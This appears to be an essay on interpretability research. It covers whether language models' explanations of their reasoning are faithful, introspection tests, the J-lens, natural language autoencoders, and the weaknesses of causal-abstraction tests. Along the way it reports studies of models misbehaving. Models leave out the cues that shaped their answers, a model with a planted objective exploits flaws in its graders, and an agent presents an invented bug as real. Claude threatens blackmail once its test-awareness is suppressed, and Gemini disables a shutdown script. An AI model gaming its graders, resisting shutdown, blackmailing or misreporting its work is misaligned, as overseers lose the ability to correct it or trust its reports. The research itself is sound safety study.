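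Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a likely reason why a model's explanation of how it adds can differ from the method it uses. The model may learn to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote, but it has to learn to add without such help. Adding and explaining addition are then separate abilities. Haiku is like Ryle's chess pupil, who recites maxims that don't guide his moves, except that Haiku gets the right result.

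The philosopher John Zerilli has argued that explanations of a network can be useful without being complete. A manager who gives her reasons for hiring someone leaves out nearly everything that happened in her brain, but we still learn something from her answer. This is a good reply to the complaint that a model's account leaves things out. But Haiku's account describes steps that didn't happen, which is a different fault.

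The account still justifies the answer, since anyone can follow the steps and confirm that the sum is 95. But it would mislead anyone trying to predict Haiku's mistakes, because a model that combines a sum's rough size with its last digit could be wrong by ten even on a sum like 31 + 52, which requires no carrying.

### Reasons that go unmentioned

Haiku answered first and explained afterwards, so its explanation can't have helped produce the answer. When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the text can affect the answer but may still omit what determined it.

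In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions to test whether models' written reasoning would mention them. In some prompts, the right answer to every worked example was A. In others, the user suggested an answer. When the cues pointed to wrong answers, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models' written reasoning almost never mentioned the cues and instead gave other reasons for the answers the cues favoured.

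Newer models do better but still leave out a lot. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave hints to models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%.

These experiments show that a cue affected the model's answer, but not how. In one case, circuit tracing showed the steps in between. Haiku had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the user claimed to have got 4 by hand. Haiku's written working gave the cosine as 0.8. The attribution graph indicated that it had worked backwards, dividing the user's answer of 4 by 5 to get 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku's working changed to match. In a similar problem that needed the square root of 0.64, Haiku did calculate the root, and it reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

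The two pieces of working look equally convincing, but anyone can tell them apart by changing the suggested answer, even without access to the network's internals.

### Habits that models can describe

Models can sometimes describe their own habits accurately without being taught the descriptions. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a habit, such as choosing the riskier of two gambles. The examples never described the habit, but the models could often name it afterwards.

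In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these experiments on open models, training only a very small addition to a single layer. In one, the model learned a game in which it had to get the user to say a secret word without saying it itself.

| Trained habit | Example of a question | Answers that matched the habit |
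|---|---|---|
| Choosing risky gambles | Do you prefer risk or safety? | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | Is the code you write vulnerable? | 85% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | Which of these ten words do you want the user to say? | 66% |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | The same | 56% |

Adding one fixed list of numbers to the model's activations produced nearly the same self-descriptions as the training did. This suggests that a push towards risk could affect both the gambles the model chooses and the words it uses to describe itself. The description would then be reliable because it shares a cause with the choices, even if the model did not observe them.

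The researchers also found little sign of a general ability to observe habits. The lists for risk and for insecure code pointed in almost unrelated directions, and the list for risk led a model to describe its code as insecure only about 20% of the time.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that models know something about themselves that others can't easily learn. The researchers trained models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical questions, and trained other models on the same data to predict those answers. A model predicted its own behaviour better than the other models did, which we wouldn't expect if it had only learned from the data. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. But a model might do this by working out what it would answer and then describing the result, in which case it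 could know what it would do without knowing why.

### Injecting a concept

Researchers can check a self-report more directly if they put something into the network and then ask about it. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for counting a self-report as introspection:

1. The report is accurate.
2. It depends on the state it describes. A model that calls itself a transformer only because its training taught it to say so fails this condition.
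3. The influence runs inside the network. A model that infers from its own strange remarks that something is wrong doesn't qualify.
4. The model registers the state before putting it into words. It isn't enough for the state to make a certain word more likely.

Lindsey used 50 words to test whether a model could detect thoughts injected into its activations. For each word, he recorded the model's activations just before it replied to a request to talk about the word, then subtracted the average for other words. He told the model that researchers could inject thoughts, added one of these patterns to its activations and asked whether it detected anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then identified it correctly.

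The table gives results for Claude Opus 4.1, which did best along with Opus 4.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Word injected at the best layer and strength | Success in about 20% of trials |
| Nothing injected | No false alarms in 100 trials |
| Random pattern at greater strength | Reported an injection in 9 of 100 trials |
| Word injected, with an invitation to discuss any concept if it detects nothing | Detection in 18% of 50 trials |
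| Word injected, but asked only whether it is experiencing anything unusual | 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection |

A pattern for "bread" might make the model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming to detect a thought would give it a way to do so. The invitation to discuss any concept addresses this explanation, because it let the model talk about bread whether or not it claimed a detection. The model still claimed detections about as often. Lindsey also injected the patterns during unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no". This didn't produce more "yes" answers, so the patterns were not just making the model agreeable.

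The results depend heavily on post-training. Some versions of Claude trained to avoid refusals often reported concept injections that hadn't happened. Models without post-training gave many false alarms and had no net success. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also found moderate detection rates without false alarms, with the best results from post-trained assistant personas. Models can also be trained directly to report injected concepts. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a DeepSeek model with only 7 billion parameters learned to do this and correctly named "volcano", a concept absent from its training examples.

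Because the model detects only 20% of injected words and has almost no false alarms, a "yes" is much more informative than a "no". If researchers inject a word in half of all trials and the model says "no" whenever it misses one, a "no" still leaves a 44% chance that they injected a word. In later experiments, open models could often detect an injection but not identify the word, and instead guessed a common, concrete one such as "apple".

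In another experiment, Lindsey asked the model about something closer to a decision. He showed it a sentence unrelated to bread, asked which word came to mind and forced it to reply "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model normally said the word was an accident. When Lindsey added the pattern for "bread" to the activations from before the reply, the model more often said it had meant the word. It evidently used a record of its earlier state to judge whether it had intended the reply. But it also made up a reason for having thought of bread, so a report can draw on a real internal state and still contain an invented explanation.

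### Words a model is ready to use

If models can report some of their internal states but not others, the two kinds may differ inside the network. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) looks for such a difference in several Claude models. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that we become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once. The researchers take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

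Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change to the running total $h$ at one layer affects the final layer. A Jacobian is a table of such effects. The researchers average it over many positions in a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer, $t$ is the position of the change and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. To read a particular state, they use the average in place of all the remaining layers:

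$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

The function norm rescales the result, $W_U$ converts it into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words that the state generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. Averaging over many texts matters because a state may prepare the model to produce a word that it never produces in this particular text.

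For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" at intermediate layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

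These word patterns make up a small part of what the model represents. About 25 are active at once, and they never account for more than a tenth of the variation in activations. Yet they strongly affect what the model reports. In one experiment, researchers prompted the model to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and then name it. They built a pattern for each item without using the lens, then split it into the part that the word patterns could express and the remainder. The first part contained only 6–7% of the variation. Replacing it with the same part of another item's pattern put that other item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%.

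The method is designed to find patterns that a model can put into words, so it is not very surprising that these patterns affect what the model says. More interestingly, they also affect its silent reasoning. To look for tasks that don't depend on these patterns, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the active pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French".

| Task | Result after the swap |
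|---|---|
| Name the language | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Still notices an inserted French sentence |

Every task requires information about the language, but only the first two use the copy that the model can report. Line length showed the same pattern. Claude can break lines at about the right column without any number appearing in the lens. When the researchers asked Claude for the number of characters, numbers did appear, and replacing those in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same replacement did not change where Claude broke the line.

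The researchers also removed the ten strongest word patterns at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. At full strength, this reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but hardly affected tasks such as judging whether a text is positive or negative. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

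### Rules, skills and reports

This division resembles Dreyfus's distinction between a novice, who follows rules he can state, and an expert, who no longer needs them. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) similarly describes continuing a Spanish passage as a skill Claude has practised on enormous amounts of text, like people's ability to speak grammatically without thinking about grammar.

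A process that a model can't report may still follow a rule. The small networks that add by rotating around a circle carry out a precise procedure but can't report anything. A network can have tacit knowledge of a rule, in Davies's sense, whether or not the rule's terms appear in the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues have no way to predict which tasks will depend on the reportable patterns. They sometimes define a task as automatic by whether it depends on those patterns, so "automatic" doesn't always mean what it would for a person.

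The division may help to explain Haiku's story about carrying the 1. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49, at successively later layers. The model may be able to report the result of each step but not how it got from 4 and 17 to 21. If asked how, it could only give the textbook method. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), by neuroscientists who helped to develop the workspace theory, compares Haiku's account with choice blindness, in which people explain a choice they didn't make. In the best-known experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces, an experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph, and many gave reasons for preferring it. Dehaene and Naccache add that there isn't yet enough evidence for the parallel in language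 models.

Nanda, who contributed to the same commentary, reproduced the core findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. He is convinced that models have a working memory for intermediate results, but has no strong opinion on whether it resembles a global workspace. He expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce false positives. It can name only concepts that correspond to a single token and, like a list of features, doesn't show how the active concepts fit together. Interventions that use the lens often fail. When Gurnee and colleagues used it to swap one country, month, animal or number for another in a range of questions, only 76 of 192 swaps produced the expected answer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey have since developed a version of the lens that identifies intermediate steps more reliably, mainly by discarding groups of activations that add noise to the average.

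Changing what a model would say about its decisions can change the decisions. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles that fitted the situation. They then tested it without interruptions in cases where an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. On a scale from 0 (openly admitting the invention) to 1 (presenting the bug as real), the model's average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after the training. Removing the word patterns related to ethics and reflection raised it to 0.22. Nanda considers this only weak evidence for the workspace account, because other theories could also have suggested the training. The experiment does show that words a model never writes can affect what it does.

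### Turning activations into text

A list of words still leaves a reader to guess what the model was doing with them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), published in May, describes a method that produces whole sentences. It uses two further copies of the model. The first, the verbalizer $V$, receives an activation $h$ and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor $R$, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation:

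$$h \;\longrightarrow\; \text{text} = V(h) \;\longrightarrow\; \hat{h} = R(\text{text})$$

Training rewards the pair for making $\hat{h}$ similar to $h$. Nobody has to know what the activation means, because omitting something important from the description should make the activation harder to rebuild. In this respect the method works like a sparse autoencoder, with text in place of a list of features.

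Accurate reconstruction shows that a description carries information about the activation, but not that every sentence in it is true. A description might include a false detail that does little harm to the reconstruction, or the two copies might come to use a phrase in a way that no human reader would. In one case, the verbalizer wrongly described a text as containing the words "Wearing my white jacket". Researchers can catch such errors by checking the text, but they can't check a claim about the model's reasoning in the same way. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods.

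One test used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to have a hidden motive, which produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Without access to the training data, an auditor using the new method identified the motive in 12–15% of attempts. Without the method, fewer than 3% of attempts succeeded, even with other interpretability tools. Most attempts failed even with the method, but the descriptions contain useful information that is hard to get elsewhere.

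The method also suggests that recent models' written reasoning still omits things that may matter. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions, such as deleting important files, while programming, 16% of the method's descriptions showed signs that Claude suspected it was being tested, though it never wrote this down. The figure was 26% for problems from a well-known coding benchmark and less than 1% for ordinary conversations.

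The J-lens provides some evidence that a suspicion a model doesn't mention can affect its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail in a staged scenario in which it faced being shut down, and the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model read the prompt. When researchers suppressed patterns of this kind, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Nanda thinks the effect is probably real, but points out that suppressing the pattern for a word also makes the model less likely to write that word, and what it writes early in a reply can change what it does later.

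## Whether the tests can tell explanations apart

Researchers usually test an explanation of a network's internals by changing those internals and observing the effect, as when they replaced the representation of Texas with that of California inside the language model Haiku. Passing such a test supports an explanation only if a wrong explanation would probably have failed, and wrong explanations can pass surprisingly easily.

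### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the general theory behind these tests, which treats an explanation as a small algorithm with intermediate steps. A researcher matches each step to a part of the network, then performs the same interchange intervention on the step and the matching part. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the algorithm and the network always give the same output after these interventions.

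Take a made-up network that adds three numbers using two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = x + y, \qquad h_2 = z, \qquad \text{output} = h_1 + h_2$$

Suppose one explanation is that the network adds $x$ and $y$ first and holds their sum in $h_1$, and another is that it adds $y$ and $z$ first and holds that sum in $h_1$. Both explanations give the right total for every input, so both have perfect fidelity. To tell them apart, we run the network on one input (the base) and replace $h_1$ with its value from another input (the source).

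| Base | Source | Prediction if $x+y$ comes first | Prediction if $y+z$ comes first | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 7 | 9 + 3 = 12 | 1 + 12 = 13 | 12 |
| 5, 0, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 9 + 3 = 12 | 1 + 11 = 12 | 12 |

The bottom row shows that some swaps can't distinguish the accounts, so researchers use many. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines the usual score, interchange intervention accuracy or IIA, as a proportion:

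$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps after which network and algorithm agree}}{\text{all swaps tested}}$$

If we pick all the numbers at random from 0 to 9, the correct account scores 100% and the wrong one scores 6.7%. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), an algorithm that scores 100% abstracts the network exactly, and one that scores less abstracts it approximately.

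Trained networks rarely keep each quantity in its own neuron. Suppose the two neurons held $u = x+y+z$ and $w = x+y-z$, and the output was $u$. For the inputs in the top row of the table, replacing $u$ changes the output to 16 and replacing $w$ leaves it at 6, so neither gives the correct 12. But half the sum of the neurons is $x+y$, and half their difference is $z$. If we change $x+y$ from 3 to 9, keep $z$ at 3 and recompute the neurons, $u$ becomes 12.

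Researchers call such a change of coordinates an alignment map. In distributed alignment search, a training procedure adjusts the map so that the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, such as both pairs matching or both differing. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the results. Earlier work had found no sets of neurons that corresponded to these steps, but rotating the coordinates of a layer was enough to reveal the steps.

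Because the search selects whatever map makes the test succeed, a high score may be due as much to the map as to the network.

### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations of a single network could pass the standard tests. Their network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute this is "either, but not both". Another is "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both give the same answer for every input but use different intermediate steps.

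The researchers tested every possible circuit by removing the rest of the network, and found 85 that still got every answer right. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons with logical operations, such as "and" or "or", that fitted the neurons' activations. There were an average of about 536 ways per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

They also did the reverse, starting from two algorithms and searching for neurons that matched their steps under interchange interventions. Both algorithms reached an IIA of 100%, and there were 159 ways to place one or the other in the network.

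The problem was worse in larger networks, where the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the number of neurons per hidden layer rose from two to five. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of circuits, but only up to about four functions.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself, and that describing it in more or less detail gives further interpretations. These are compatible, so a pluralist can accept them all. But Méloux and colleagues kept the level of detail fixed, so many of their explanations disagree about what the network computes or where.

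The problem is probably less severe for richer tasks than the counts suggest. Exclusive or has only four basic inputs and two possible answers, so a wrong account is fairly likely to match the network by luck. The wrong account of the adding network failed over 90% of swaps because that network has many possible answers. Some of the 85 circuits may also differ only in connections that have little effect.

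Still, nobody has shown that the problem goes away in large models. When Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. The researchers ask whether we should dismiss a completely different explanation just because it uses one more neuron.

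### Any algorithm, any network

A more serious failure can occur when the alignment map is allowed to be any reversible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that almost any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of almost any network that performs the task. The proof assumes that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input, that each layer has, for every possible output, a state that would produce it, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps.

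In the proof, the map itself performs the algorithm's computation. Suppose the adding network had extra neurons that recorded $x$, $y$ and $z$ separately, and we wanted to show, wrongly, that it adds $y$ and $z$ first. We can build a map that identifies the input from the network's state, computes $y+z$, puts the result in one coordinate and records the input in the others.

Swapping that one coordinate gives combinations such as "the input is 1, 2, 3 and $y+z$ is 12". No real input produces this combination, so we can choose which state it stands for, and we pick an unused one that makes the network output 13. If we do the same for every impossible combination, the wrong account's IIA rises to 100%.

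This trick does not work on the original two-neuron network. The inputs 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3 leave the network in the same state, although $y+z$ is 5 for the first and 4 for the second, so no map can recover $y+z$ from that state.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that training can find such maps in practice. In one of their texts, Juana and Kristi find a mango, and the text ends "Kristi gave it to", which the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks whether the giver was named first or second and outputs the other name. With a flexible map, the algorithm reached an IIA of 100% on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. They could also match it to small trained models that never learned the task.

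An untrained model can't be following the algorithm, so the algorithm must have come from the map. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle used similar arguments against simple theories of what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. They argued that if we may pair the system's states with a program's states however we like, far too many things would count as running the program.

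### Which maps to allow

The usual remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. One reason is that later layers can easily read information stored along a direction, so a quantity the network uses is likely to be stored that way. In the experiment on names, simple maps gave more sensible results, coming close to a perfect score only for the fully trained model.

The assumption that features are directions may be false for some networks. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols store them in nested layers, like an onion, which no rotation can separate. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a large pre-trained language model. A test limited to rotations also can't provide evidence that features are directions, because it assumes they are.

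Prediction is a better ground for telling explanations apart. When Sutter and colleagues tested their flexible maps on names that weren't in the maps' training data, accuracy was low. A map that works like a lookup table can't predict new cases. Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense whenever some map exists, but they don't think this always explains anything. If we say that a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by a general procedure, we should expect her to manage pairs of arrows too.

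They cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues in which internal variables, found with simple maps, helped predict whether a model would succeed on variants of a task. For instance, a model might have to judge whether a price lies between two numbers when the price is in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

We can also count the map as part of the explanation. An algorithm with three steps is short, but if it fits the network only through a map with thousands of learned numbers, the whole explanation is long. Researchers faced the same choice earlier with probes. They tried measuring a probe's complexity as well as its accuracy but, as Sutter and colleagues note, never agreed on how to balance the two.

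### Success by a route the network doesn't use

Simple maps can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how an intervention can activate a normally inactive pathway. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first is 1 for some inputs and −1 for others, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0, though any other value would change the output. This network doesn't use the difference between the two kinds of input.

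Now suppose a search selects the diagonal direction, which mixes both neurons equally. The base state is (−1, 0) and the source state is (1, 0). Replacing the whole base state with the source state gives (1, 0) and leaves the output unchanged. But moving the base along the diagonal until it matches the source in that direction gives (0, 1), which activates the second neuron and changes the output. This change could be mistaken for evidence that the network stores the difference between base and source along the diagonal.

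Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in a language model completing sentences about who gave something to whom. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares their figures. Replacing the activations along one direction in a feed-forward block reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while replacing the block's entire activation increased it by 8%.

That comparison doesn't always expose false successes. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that the direction Makelov and colleagues considered genuine also had a larger effect than replacing the whole state. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who helped to develop the search method, replied that a real representation may well overlap with directions that later layers ignore, and that the intervention remains useful for prediction and control. A surprisingly large effect is therefore a reason for further checks but doesn't prove an illusion.

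In November 2026, a related group found a wider class of false successes. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) chose a rule that no competent English speaker follows, in which male subjects take "is" and female subjects take "are". They searched the language model Pythia-1b for a feature that carries out this rule, and found one using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Swapping this feature between sentences about men and women made the model favour singular or plural verbs in line with the rule.

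The model represents gender in one direction, and another direction affects whether verbs are singular or plural. The map joined the two, even though the model doesn't follow the rule. Unlike the sleeping neuron in the example above, both directions can be active in ordinary text, so the altered states need not be unusual. The researchers also proved that such "parasite features" exist for linear maps whenever the two kinds of input are far enough apart and tightly enough grouped, and, under stricter conditions, even for rotations.

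These features worked on test sentences that the search had not used, so checking new examples of the same kind isn't enough to detect them. The researchers instead compared the direction that separated the inputs with the direction that changed the output. The two were at right angles for the false rule, but could be aligned for ordinary subject-verb agreement.

This also weakens the evidence that Qwen represents converted lengths. That evidence came from swaps that relied on a trained search, and the search might have linked information about the lengths to a separate direction that controls the answer.

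### Random baselines

Comparing trained networks with untrained ones is one way to test whether a score is meaningful. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports similar scores for autoencoders on both, partly because text has recognisable patterns before any network learns from it. Even a random network turns different words into different activations, so an autoencoder can find a feature for a single word. Average scores hide a difference in the kinds of features found. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes that features from random networks tend to be simple ones like these, while those from the later layers of trained models can be more abstract.

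In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) kept the trained language model but forced either the autoencoder's directions or its pattern of activity to take random values. They compared the results with those of fully trained autoencoders.

| Test | Random baseline | Fully trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| How interpretable the features are | 0.87 | 0.90 |
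| Classifying text from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing the model's output through features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row matters most because interventions are supposed to be stricter evidence, and there a random baseline did as well as the autoencoders. None of these scores is good evidence that a particular list of features is the one the model uses, though autoencoders may still learn something.

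*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) gives a further reason for doubt. It compares autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Many features in one had no counterpart in the other, yet these unmatched features were often easy to interpret. The share of features in common tended to be smaller for larger lists of features and larger models, whereas researchers who hope for one correct list would want it to grow.

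### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can use baselines to show that a test is too easy, but to measure how often a method is right, they need cases where they know the answer in advance.

Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from features they had chosen, so the true features were known. Three of the four autoencoder designs they tried recovered only 7% to 9% of these features, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the activations. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations fairly well from mostly wrong features. Artificial data may be harder or easier than a real model's activations, so the percentages may not carry over.

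MIB, a benchmark that Aaron Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, uses real language models. One part tests how well methods locate a given intermediate variable inside a model. Trained searches like distributed alignment search did best, and autoencoder features did no better than neurons. But the "known" answer is an algorithm that people thought the model might use. If the model works differently, a method that finds the variable anyway is wrongly scored as correct.

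This may have happened with addition. One of MIB's proposed variables records whether the last digits of two two-digit numbers add to 10 or more, so that a 1 must be carried. Suppose we give Llama 3.1 8B the sum 27 + 64, which needs a carry, and replace this variable with its value from 18 + 11, which doesn't. The answer should drop from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had failed to find such a variable. *Parasite Features* reports that a slightly more flexible map succeeded, but that the result was again spurious.

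When the researchers removed the two dimensions they had identified with the map, Llama's accuracy on sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. They could also use the same carry information to change answers by amounts other than 10, which shouldn't be possible if the feature's function is to carry a 1. Models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the small drop in accuracy isn't conclusive alone, but together the two results are good evidence that the feature doesn't carry a 1. They also fit the earlier finding that GPT-J's errors of exactly 10 don't come from missed carries.

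In an audit, researchers know the right answer because they planted it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden objective. The model was first trained on documents about supposed flaws in the systems that score models' answers, and then learned to exploit some of those flaws. It went on to exploit others it had only read about. Four teams who didn't know the objective tried to discover it, and three succeeded. The fourth could only chat with the model, without access to its weights or training data.

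The successful teams combined several kinds of evidence, including autoencoder features, the model's behaviour in conversation and searches of its training data. They had to find the model's disposition to do whatever it believes its graders reward. Features gave them clues to this disposition, and the training data helped explain where it came from. They didn't have to recover a rule or a complete circuit to get the right answer.

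Training data can make such an audit much easier. Without it, the auditor that relied on text descriptions of activations usually failed to find a similar hidden motive. Planted goals may also leave clearer traces than goals that arise by accident in ordinary training. Finding a planted goal shows that a team's methods can work, but not how often they would miss an accidental one.

### Should usefulness decide?

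An audit judges an explanation partly by whether it helps someone do a job. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Nanda, proposed relying on this kind of standard much more widely. The team said it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer networks to working on problems that matter directly for AI safety. It now measures progress by proxy tasks, which have a clear result and stand in for the real aim.

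The team's work on autoencoders was one reason for the change. In 2024 it had made autoencoders better at reconstructing activations, but it couldn't tell how much a somewhat lower error mattered. It learned far more from practical comparisons, such as testing how well autoencoder features detected harmful requests.

The team's leading example of success comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour 0% of the time on the company's existing tests, but it had also become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. Autoencoder features did no better than the simple vector. The result helped researchers judge the model before release, whether or not the vector matches a single concept inside the model.

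Sometimes the team could tell explanations apart by changing the prompt, without looking inside the model. While solving a series of mathematics problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. It could have been trying to keep running, but its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the team made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This test could separate the two explanations because they predict different responses to a clearer instruction.

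Anthropic's interpretability team reported a similar shift of priorities in December 2026, but critics of the pragmatic approach think usefulness is a poor guide to understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers who study internals take on a heavy burden that simpler methods avoid, and then have to beat those methods on the same measure. The work that survives is the work that scored well, which may not be the work that explained the most. One reader of DeepMind's proposal objected that major discoveries rarely begin with a plan for using them, citing Newton and Darwin. Others replied that most progress comes in small practical steps.

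The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* counts testing a hypothesis's prediction as a proxy task. On that view, using an explanation to correctly predict a surprising result shows that the explanation is useful. The team objects mainly to work that could fail without anyone being able to tell.

Usefulness can mean control or prediction, though, and an explanation can provide one without the other. The false carry feature gives a researcher good control over Llama's answers, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know how Llama adds or what might make it fail. It would meet a standard based on control alone, but fail one based on prediction once someone asked what should happen without the feature.

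Full mechanistic explanations would be most valuable in situations that nobody can test in advance. Successful predictions in ordinary cases may not be enough to establish how a model will behave when it has far more power than any experiment can safely give it. Compact proofs show what a stronger guarantee could look like, but researchers have them only for small networks and parts of slightly larger ones. DeepMind's team thinks some researchers should continue this kind of basic science, but its members disagree about how much priority it should get.
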